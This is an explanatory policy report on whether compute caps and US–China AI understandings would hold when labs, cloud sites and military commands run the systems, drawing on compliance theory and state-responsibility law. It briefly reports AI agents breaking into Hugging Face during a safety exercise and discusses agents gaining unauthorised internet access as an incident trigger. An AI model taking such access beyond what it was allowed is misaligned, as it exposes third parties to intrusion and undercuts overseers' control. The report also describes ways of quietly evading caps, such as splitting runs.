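# Do international AI agreements hold when local military or corporate units control operations?

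## Who signs AI agreements and who runs the systems

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between governments about how their countries will build and use the technology. The existing agreements are few and loose. Proposals for stronger ones include a limit on the size of the models that anyone may train. Under both existing and proposed agreements, the government that signs seldom runs the systems. Private companies train most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and military commands, contractors and data-centre operators run much of the resulting technology. Whether an agreement holds depends on these organisations as well as on the government that signed it.

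Suppose two governments agree that nobody in either country may spend more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on a single training run. A company team in one of the countries starts a run on 30,000 advanced chips. It reaches the limit after about 96 days, but the model is still improving, so the team lets the run continue until day 120. The finished model has used about 24 per cent more computation than the agreement allows, and the president who signed the agreement has never heard of the model. An army command training a model for its own use could do the same under secrecy rules that keep most of its own government from finding out. If the other country finds out, it must judge whether its partner cheated, ignored the breach or lost control of its own people, and it will probably have little evidence.

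### What a cap on training would measure

Developers make a model by training it, using software that feeds it enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Deployment is the next stage, in which customers, employees or soldiers use the finished model. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months in data centres, which are buildings with the power supply and cooling the chips need. Analysts often measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the US company Nvidia.

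A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule restricts training or requires a report. The sum behind it is short:

total operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip (operations per second) × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 30,000 H100s perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁶ after about 8.3 million seconds, the 96 days in the example. An outsider may be able to estimate the number of chips from the building and its power supply, but how hard the chips worked, for how long and on which job is recorded in the operator's logs. The team can also partly decide what counts as one run. It can stop on day 90 and continue from the saved model under a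 new project name, and unless the agreement adds successive stages together, both runs stay under the cap.

Laws already use computing thresholds to trigger duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but still allows them to train such models. A cap on training would also leave deployment unrestricted. A company can copy a finished model's files to other sites, and keeping a promise about the model's use, such as requiring a human to approve a strike, depends on the settings and orders at every site where it runs.

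### Two chains from signature to operation

In this report, the centre is the authority that made a commitment or answers for it. This is a national government, or a company's leadership if the company itself made the pledge. The local unit is the body that runs a system from day to day, which may be a military command, a company team, a data-centre operator or a contractor. The local unit usually has operational control, the practical power to start, alter or stop a training run or a deployment.

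When a government signs a military AI agreement, its defence ministry turns the text into regulations and orders. The ministry can weaken the agreement at this stage by writing the rules narrowly or exempting classified programmes. A command then applies the orders to its own operations, and under pressure it may decide that an urgent mission falls outside them. The unit below it operates the system and its settings, and its members can approve the machine's recommendations so quickly that the human decision becomes a formality. A contractor maintains the model and may retrain it under a contract older than the agreement. Reports go back up through these same groups, so the ministry often has to learn of a breach from people who have a reason to keep quiet about it.

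The corporate chain also begins with a government's signature, but a government usually cannot command a private company as it commands an army. It needs a law or licence condition and a regulator to apply it. Without these, the commitment does not reach the company. The regulator relies heavily on what companies report. A company's board can adopt the cap as policy but let a research team with a release date to meet decide what counts as a run. The chain ends at the cloud site, a data centre that rents out computing power. Its operator can see which chips are busy and how much electricity they use, but often does not know what the customer is training or who is backing the customer. The site may also be in a country that has not signed the agreement.

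US export controls on chips show how rules can fail at the companies that have to carry them out. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but it relies on manufacturers, dealers and data-centre operators abroad to apply the rules. In early December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, is suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. Chinese companies could also rent such chips remotely from data centres in third countries, a route that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. These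 controls are poor evidence of how a jointly agreed cap would fare, because one country imposed them and China opposes them.

### Ordered, tolerated and unauthorised breaches

An ordered breach is one that the central government decided on. For example, a cabinet committee might tell a military laboratory to train a model at three times the agreed cap and to record the electricity as used by a steelworks.

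In a tolerated breach, a local unit exceeds the limit and the centre lets it continue, either knowing about it or choosing not to look. For example, an inspector might notice that a company's site has drawn full power for a month after its declared run ended. The minister, who wants the company to stay ahead of its foreign rivals, tells her not to investigate.

An unauthorised breach happens without the centre's knowledge or against its orders. For example, a regulator tells a company to stop a run at the cap, but the head of research restarts it overnight and records it as a test of the cooling system.

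The same act can be classified differently depending on which promise it breaks. If the chief executive approved that restart without the regulator's knowledge, it is an unauthorised breach of the government's agreement but an ordered breach of the company's own safety pledge. If the government later learns of the run and lets it finish, it is then tolerating the breach of its agreement.

Whether a government ordered a breach, tolerated it or had no part in it matters to other parties because it affects what they can expect next. A government that ordered a breach has probably given up on the agreement, and its partner may want to retaliate or withdraw. If a rogue team acted alone, retaliation would punish a government that still wants the agreement to work. It would do more good for that government to explain the breach, give access to the site and tighten its domestic rules. A government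 that tolerates a breach has the power to stop it, so outside pressure may succeed.

The three can look alike from abroad. Observers who detect a busy data centre or a surprisingly capable model learn little about who approved what, and a government caught in an ordered breach has a strong incentive to blame a rogue team. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a related difficulty with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. He wrote that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

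One argument for ignoring intent is that an oversized model is equally dangerous whoever approved it, and puts a rival that kept to the cap at the same disadvantage. A party could therefore hold the other government responsible for every breach on its territory, which would give that government a strong reason to watch its companies and military commands. But the party would then treat some accidents as hostile acts.

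### The commitments that exist

The main commitments in December 2026 that bear on frontier AI or its military use are political or voluntary.

| Commitment | Parties | Subject | Legal force | Verification | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AI companies from several countries | Safety policies for frontier AI | Voluntary pledge | Mainly the companies' own publications | Company teams and cloud sites |
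| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | US, China | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political understanding | No public method | Nuclear commands |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | Talks on risks and benefits; communication about incidents | Political statements | No public method | Companies, armed forces and other operators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (domestic) | US government, six US companies | Internal controls and outside audit | Voluntary | Auditors that the companies hire; board review | Company teams and cloud sites |
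| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US, China | Human involvement in major military decisions | Spoken; no written text | No public method | Military commands and units |

The Shenzhen understanding rests on US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes the narrower nuclear understanding of 2024 as a forerunner of the Shenzhen one. Under the White House Accord, the companies that signed have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*.

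### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Of these commitments, the incident channel comes closest to addressing the problem of local units, because it concerns events that a government may not have ordered or foreseen. It grew out of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue. Neither man commands an army or supervises AI companies.

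Chinese President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington, and when it ended on 25 September each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both. Both passages describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in the autumn and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither limits training or provides for inspection.

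The US and Chinese statements differ slightly in wording. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government wrote of "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. In a statement carried by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This difference has little effect for now, since Trump uses the new term for AI in general. It could matter if one government later argued that an accident with an ordinary system was an AI incident but not an "SI incident". The statements also differ on the date of the next exchange, which the White House placed "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". In the US text the countries have already "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agree to establish it.

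Both texts share a larger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A channel also doesn't help much if one government has heard nothing from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

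Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with models from the US company OpenAI had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That focus would exclude many of the intrusions covered by Triolo's trigger.

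Chinese commentary lists similar open points. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, called for common risk grades and for rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. It also proposed consequences for a side that fails to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November.

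Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). UDN gave a separate date for the dialogue itself, 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. It remains unclear whether the delegations met on the 27th or settled anything about the channel.

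No binding international limit on frontier training appears to exist in December 2026. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap training, and it excludes national defence. A cap does not seem close either. Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in the November article in The Straits Times.

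Because there is no such limit to observe, the evidence on whether one would hold has to be indirect. It comes from theories of compliance, the law on state responsibility, studies of armed forces and past breaches of other agreements, the conduct of militaries and AI companies, and tests of verification methods.

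## Theories of compliance when the signatory does not control the operator

Many theories of international cooperation treat a state as a single actor that makes a promise and then decides whether to keep it, so any violation is deliberate. Putnam's (1988) account of negotiation in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* also allows for a government that wants to keep its word but fails.

### Promises a government cannot deliver

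In Putnam's account, a leader plays a two-level game, bargaining with foreign governments over a text while also needing legislators, ministries, companies or unions at home to accept it. Putnam calls this acceptance "ratification", and the term covers any domestic decision that endorses or implements the deal, including decisions by government agencies as well as votes in parliament. In one of his examples, a debtor country's government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, and ratification fails if the trade unions then withhold their cooperation. A laboratory that refuses to stop a training run at an agreed cap would be in much the same position as those unions.

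A leader's "win-set" is the set of deals the leader could get accepted at home, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set helps a negotiator, who can truthfully say that people at home would reject anything more. But it also raises the risk that the government signs something it cannot carry out.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but decides it is better off breaking it, from involuntary defection, in which the government cannot keep it because ratification failed. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for instance, US negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress did not approve the change.

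An ordered breach is a voluntary defection, and an unauthorised breach is an involuntary one. A tolerated breach falls between the two, because the government could stop the unit but might suffer serious political damage if it did. Unauthorised breaches fit the involuntary category imperfectly. When Congress rejects a deal, it does so in public, and the other country soon knows that the deal has failed. A company team exceeds a cap quietly, perhaps years after the signing, and its government may go on reporting full compliance in good faith. Putnam also points out that involuntary defection depends on uncertainty, since negotiators who knew exactly what people at home would accept would never bring back anything else. The less a government knows about what its companies and commands intend, the greater this risk.

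Putnam's main case is encouraging. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and US President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could have taken their concessions and done nothing. In April 1979 he still decided to free prices, in stages meant to bring them to world levels by October 1981, some months later than he had promised. Putnam attributes the success to groups inside each government that already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to win the argument at home. A cap on AI training might find similar allies among regulators or companies' safety staff. But Carter could free oil prices by administrative decision, whereas a government that promises a cap needs its laboratories to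 act.

### Whether breaches call for help or punishment

In the 1990s scholars disagreed about why states break agreements and what to do about it. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally intend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, but think it more useful than the opposite assumption. They argue that officials lack the time to keep reassessing whether a treaty serves their interests, so following it becomes routine. Governments also negotiate at length to get terms they can accept, and they feel some obligation to obey the law.

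If most governments mean to comply, most breaches must have causes other than bad faith. Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and the time that large social and economic changes take. In one of their examples of ambiguity, Congress insisted that tests for President Reagan's planned missile defences in space stay within a strict reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each test. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but they were secret and usually depended on design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI company's private definition of a "single training run" could cause a similar dispute without anyone intending to cheat.

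Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity comes closest to the problem of local units. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a government can comply with a ban on atmospheric tests by not testing. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions is aimed at power stations and drivers, so the government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them. Chayes and Chayes note that even rich Western states cannot be confident that such a system will work. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control exports were presumably at their highest. A cap on AI training would resemble the sulphur treaty wherever private companies do the training.

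The remedies that follow from this view are clearer rules, better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes would also accept some non-compliance. Drivers on US interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. That tolerance makes sense where each breach does little harm. Chayes and Chayes expect states to be stricter about security treaties, though they find some tolerance there too. Such tolerance would be hard to extend to a training run far above a cap, because the owner could copy the finished model and later compliance would not undo the breach.

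Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, named this approach the managerial school and disputed its conclusions. They accept that states mostly comply, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that lost three-quarters of them make no more mistakes at concerts than others. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

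A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms agreements were shallow by this measure. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues built a model in which two countries agree to cut tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The percentages are specific to the example, but the general conclusion is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment.

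The historical record does not settle whether deep agreements need enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that some had no enforcement provisions, including the treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They doubt how deep these agreements were, since the Soviet Union soon collapsed and might have cut its weapons anyway.

The managerial school would expect most breaches of a cap on the size of training runs to be unintentional. They would cluster where the text was vague or the regulator had too few engineers, and would become rarer as everyone settled on definitions. The enforcement school would ask how high the cap was set. Laboratories might comply perfectly with a cap ten times higher than any planned run, but only because it required no change in their plans. If the cap were just below the next generation of models, the richest and most capable laboratories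 would be tempted to breach it, even though they understood the rules perfectly well. A fixed cap would also become more demanding over time, because improving chips and plans for larger runs would leave it further below what companies would otherwise do. Good compliance in the first two years would therefore be weak evidence of compliance in the tenth.

The enforcement argument seems stronger for a strict cap, because competition gives developers a large incentive to exceed it. The managerial argument probably better describes the early years, when the parties are still working out what counts as a run.

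Both schools mostly discuss the incentives of governments. But Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders deliberately keep the penalties for trade violations fairly low so that they can give in to a protectionist industry when doing so benefits them. A government with a favoured AI company might want the same freedom, and so negotiate an agreement that leaves room for tolerated breaches.

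### The local unit as an agent

Writing about environmental rules in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon (2021) argue that researchers still need to look inside both the state and the firm. Economists' standard tool for this is the principal-agent model, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who has different aims and whose actions the principal cannot fully see. An example is a business owner who hires a manager.

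In principal-agent terms, the government that signs an AI agreement is the principal and the local unit is the agent. The government wants the benefits of the agreement, while the research team wants the best possible model and the commander wants a system that works in the next operation. The government cannot see what the unit does, because the unit keeps the logs. It can respond by monitoring the unit or punishing breaches, but inspectors need money and technical skill, and a government may not want to punish a company that its army depends on. Armed forces also differ in how much control they give local officers. Assertive command keeps control at the top, while delegative command gives local officers more freedom to act.

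A simple condition shows why a penalty on a state may not restrain its units. Suppose a unit breaches whenever it gains more than it expects to lose:

g > d × f × S

Here g is the unit's gain, d is the chance of detection, S is the penalty on the state and f is the share of S that the state passes down to the unit. With invented numbers, let g = 10, d = 0.5 and S = 100. If the state passes down the whole penalty (f = 1), the unit expects to lose 50 to gain 10, so it complies. If the state passes down only a tenth (f = 0.1), the expected loss falls to 5 and the unit breaches. The expected loss equals the gain at f = 0.2, so the unit breaches below that share and complies above it.

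The treaty and the foreign penalty are the same in both cases. A government that would itself gain 30 from a breach would still comply, because it expects to lose 50, but at f = 0.1 its unit would break the agreement anyway. Better detection would not help much, because even certain detection would raise the unit's expected loss only to 10, which equals its gain. A domestic law that penalizes the company or officer could therefore deter breaches better than a heavier foreign sanction. The legal rules on attribution determine whether a state is responsible for a unit's act, but not who inside the country bears the penalty.

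The history of oil pollution at sea gives this some support. Downs and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who found that limits on oil discharges from tankers had little success between 1954 and 1978, with discharges at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain or turn away ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance with the equipment rules became almost perfect. The penalty fell directly on the operator, so f was close to 1. But d rose at the same time, because a tank is much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean, so it is unclear from this case which change mattered more.

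The condition leaves out people who follow a rule because they think they should. Zaelke and Higdon call this the logic of appropriateness, as opposed to the logic of consequences, and recommend using both to improve compliance. An engineer who believes in the cap may refuse to exceed it even if nobody would find out. But a team that thinks a rival is about to build a decisive system may put g so high that no realistic penalty would deter it.

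### How the number of units changes the odds

A country with many reliable units can still have frequent breaches. Suppose each unit has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in any year and the units act independently. With n units, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 4.9 per cent with 5 units and 39.5 per cent with 50, or about two years in five for the larger country.

Assuming that units breach independently is a strong assumption, and it would fail if they shared orders or software. If all 50 units count their operations with the same faulty program, or receive the same circular that defines a run too generously, they may all breach together. In the extreme case, the chance of a year with any breach drops to 1 per cent, but all 50 units breach in that year. The average is still half a breach a year. To the other country, though, 50 simultaneous breaches after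 a long clean record would look very much like a government order. Rivalry could also link the units, since a company that suspects a competitor of exceeding the cap has more reason to exceed it.

### Judging a breach from outside

Putnam warned that a government might pass off a voluntary defection as involuntary. The other country cannot observe the government's intent directly, but it can treat the government's reaction to the breach as evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that reaction should change the other country's estimate that the defection was voluntary.

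Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordered breaches make up 30 per cent of all breaches and unauthorised ones 70 per cent, leaving tolerated breaches aside. Governments promptly disclose 10 per cent of the breaches they ordered and 60 per cent of the unauthorised ones. Out of 100 breaches, the numbers are then:

| Government's reaction | Ordered | Unauthorised | Total | Probability that it was ordered |
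|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure | 3 | 42 | 45 | about 7% |
| Silence | 27 | 28 | 55 | about 49% |

Disclosure lowers the probability that a breach was ordered from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent, while silence raises it only to about 49 per cent. A silent government may simply not know about the breach, and so have nothing to disclose.

The 7 per cent figure depends on governments seldom disclosing breaches that they ordered. Once a government knows that disclosure earns trust, it can prepare a confession in advance and choose a manager to dismiss. If it discloses 60 per cent of the breaches it ordered, the same rate as for unauthorised ones, then 18 of every 60 disclosed breaches are ordered. This returns the probability to 30 per cent, so the other country can't use disclosure to judge whether a breach was ordered.

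Disclosure is better evidence that a government did not order a breach when it would hurt a guilty government more than an innocent one. A guilty government loses little by announcing the breach. Handing over the site's logs and deleting the oversized model in front of foreign observers would remove much of the benefit of an ordered breach, unless the government had kept a secret copy. Putnam thought that concern for reputation would also restrain false excuses, but he left open how much a reputation belongs to a country and how much to the individual who negotiated for it.

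### What inspectors would learn

Closer monitoring would make breaches easier to detect and perhaps to explain. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a reason why governments so often refuse it. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another wants to check that it has not. The inspecting state needs enough access to have a good chance of detecting cheating. But if it learns too much about the other's defences, it may gain more from attacking or building up its own arms than from keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would be likely to expose cheating without leaving the inspected state too vulnerable.

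As an invented example, suppose a cap on training needs at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting a breach, but any access giving more than a 50 per cent chance would show the inspecting country how to disable the other's military computing. No level of access would then satisfy both governments, even if both wanted the cap. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if there is no such trade-off between transparency and security, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the states can add monitoring until cheating is no longer worthwhile. States can also do without inspectors if satellites and spies can gather enough information from outside.

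The trade-off also makes a refusal to admit inspectors hard to interpret. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. An AI laboratory that keeps foreign inspectors out might likewise be hiding a breach or protecting unrelated secrets.

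Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose few security risks where civilian firms with no security role own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs, but much greater risks where the military owns the sites and the government controls the press. The trade-off between verification and security also worsens when an activity is small, quick or hard to distinguish from civilian work. A foreign government may therefore have the least access to the units that worry it most, such as a secretive command training its own model.

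*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, examines a related dilemma for states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies both works to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. Training clusters are relatively easy to monitor because they are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Records of how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how a company organises its most valuable process. Daley expects a loop in which a government that fears spying shares less data, doubt about its compliance grows, and the other side demands more access.

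Daley also notes that governments would make the commitment, but laboratories, cloud providers, chip manufacturers and government agencies would carry out much of it, each with different secrets and incentives. The trade-off can therefore also arise inside a country. A government might accept an inspection that a company resists to protect its training methods, or a company might accept one that the defence ministry blocks because the same data centre does military work. The government could instead inspect its own units and share only the conclusions. Foreign inspectors would then see no secrets, but the other country would have to rely on a government that might be lying or unaware of what its units were doing. Technical methods that confirm the size of a run and reveal nothing else would ease the problem, but Daley considers them unproven against a hostile state.

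## The law on breaches by units, agencies and companies

A government can be legally responsible for a breach it knew nothing about. In international law, a state commits a wrong when an act breaks one of its obligations and is attributed to it, meaning that the act counts as the state's own. Attribution therefore determines much of what one country can demand when another country's company or army unit exceeds a cap.

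The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the attribution rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The rules make no exception for AI. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applies the law on the use of force to every kind of weapon, and argues that international law covers AI in the same way.

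### When a unit's act counts as the state's

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including ministries, courts, police, armed forces at every rank, and provincial and city governments. Article 5 extends this to bodies outside the government when they exercise governmental authority granted by law, such as a company running a prison. State ownership alone does not make a state responsible for a company's conduct.

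Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and of Article 5 bodies acting in their official capacity, even if they exceed their powers or disobey orders. In 1880 a Mexican mayor sent soldiers to protect three Americans from a mob, but the soldiers fired on the Americans' house. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1926. It reasoned that soldiers who commit such acts are always disobeying some rule, so states would never be liable for them if disobedience were an excuse. The ICJ applied the same principle in 2005 to Ugandan troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The principle does not cover purely private conduct, such as an officer renting chips with his own money to train a model for a start-up.

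Article 8 covers private people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges that conduct and adopts it as its own. The ICJ found that the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, although Iran had failed to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Similarly, a government that takes a laboratory's oversized model into military service and defends the training run as national policy has probably adopted the run, though a minister's congratulations alone would probably not be enough.

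These rules do not generally depend on intent. If an army unit exceeds a cap, the state is responsible even if the cabinet had forbidden the run.

### Effective control and overall control

Disputes about contractors and companies would often depend on what "control" means in Article 8. The leading case concerned the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s with American money, training and weapons. In 1986 the ICJ held that this support was not enough to make the contras' abuses American acts. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming the rebels and using paid agents to mine Nicaraguan harbours.

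In the 1999 case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. It held that a state is responsible for an organised armed group under its "overall control", meaning that the state equips or finances the group and also helps plan its military activity. This test doesn't require proof that the state directed each operation. In 2007 the ICJ rejected it for state responsibility, but said it might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international. Effective control is therefore the better guide to how the ICJ would judge an AI case.

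Suppose a ministry pays for a laboratory's chips, appoints half its board and approves its yearly research plan. That might amount to overall control, if a court extended the Tadić test from armed groups to companies. To prove effective control, the other country would need evidence that the ministry directed the specific training run that broke the agreement, such as an instruction to continue past the agreement's cap. That evidence would probably be in internal messages, which a foreign government would be unlikely to obtain.

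### Due diligence and the Alabama

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain a private company. Under the duty of due diligence, the state must take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms by actors it does not direct. The classic case is the Alabama arbitration of 1872.

During the American Civil War, agents of the Confederacy ordered warships from private shipyards in neutral Britain. The US minister in London sent the British government evidence about a ship under construction at Birkenhead. The papers lay for days with a government lawyer who had fallen seriously ill. By the time his colleagues advised seizing the ship, in July 1862, it was leaving on a supposed trial trip. The ship, renamed the Alabama, took on its guns near the Azores, then captured or destroyed more than 60 merchant ships.

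In 1871 the two countries agreed to arbitrate. Their treaty required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone fitting out a warship if the government had reasonable grounds to believe the ship would fight a friendly state. Britain denied that this had been the law in 1862, but let the arbitrators apply it. They ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the Alabama and two other ships. The United States did not have to show that Britain had ordered the ships or secretly approved of them.

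The arbitrators held that the care a government owes grows with the risk to the other state. They also rejected Britain's plea that its domestic law gave it too little power to act. A government with no statute for stopping a training run could expect the same plea to fail, and this may become a problem for the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a system for classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech in advance that US courts seldom allow. A limit on computation is probably easier to defend, since it restricts an activity more than the exchange of ideas. But if a US court struck it down, the United States would still be bound by its promise to the other party.

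The duty depends on what a government knew or should have known, so a government gets little protection from telling its inspectors not to look. The ICJ also expects states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, it said a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters.

It is less certain that a general duty of this kind covers AI. Another article in Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. That duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad. But a model that exceeds a cap may not have harmed anyone yet, so a country that objects to the training run itself would need a treaty clause on training.

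Compensation rules have a similar limit, because they would help the victims of an AI accident but would not remove an oversized model that has caused no damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines how nuclear energy law and other regimes use shared funds and strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault.

### Treaties that make states supervise private operators

Some treaties expressly require supervision. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from their government. In January 2018 the US company Swarm Technologies had four tiny satellites launched from India after the US communications regulator had refused permission, fearing that they would be too small to track. The company later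 paid a $900,000 penalty in a settlement with the regulator, but under Article VI the United States was answerable to other countries for the satellites.

Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention works mainly through domestic criminal law. Each state must pass penal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and must apply those laws to its citizens abroad. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's international organisation. A state that passed and enforced the required laws has not necessarily broken the treaty if a private chemist secretly makes nerve gas.

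For a training cap, the space model would give the other country the stronger claim, because that country could hold the government responsible without first proving carelessness. The chemical model would directly penalise the managers who authorised the training run. An AI treaty could include both. Governments might resist the space model, because they accepted Article VI when private space activity barely existed, whereas an AI cap on this model would make them responsible from the first day for some of the world's richest companies.

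### One breach by three kinds of operator

The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a US non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, outlines a draft US–China agreement with thresholds above which training is monitored or prohibited. If a training run exceeded a cap set by a binding treaty of this type, whether a state had broken the treaty would depend on who carried out the run and what the states had promised.

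| Operator | States promise not to exceed the cap | States promise reasonable steps to prevent breaches | States guarantee that nobody will exceed the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army unit acting against orders | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Defence contractor | Breach if it used governmental authority, or if the state controlled or adopted the run | Breach in the same cases, or if the state was careless | Breach |
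| Private laboratory | Breach only if the state controlled or adopted the run | Breach in the same cases, or if the state was careless | Breach |

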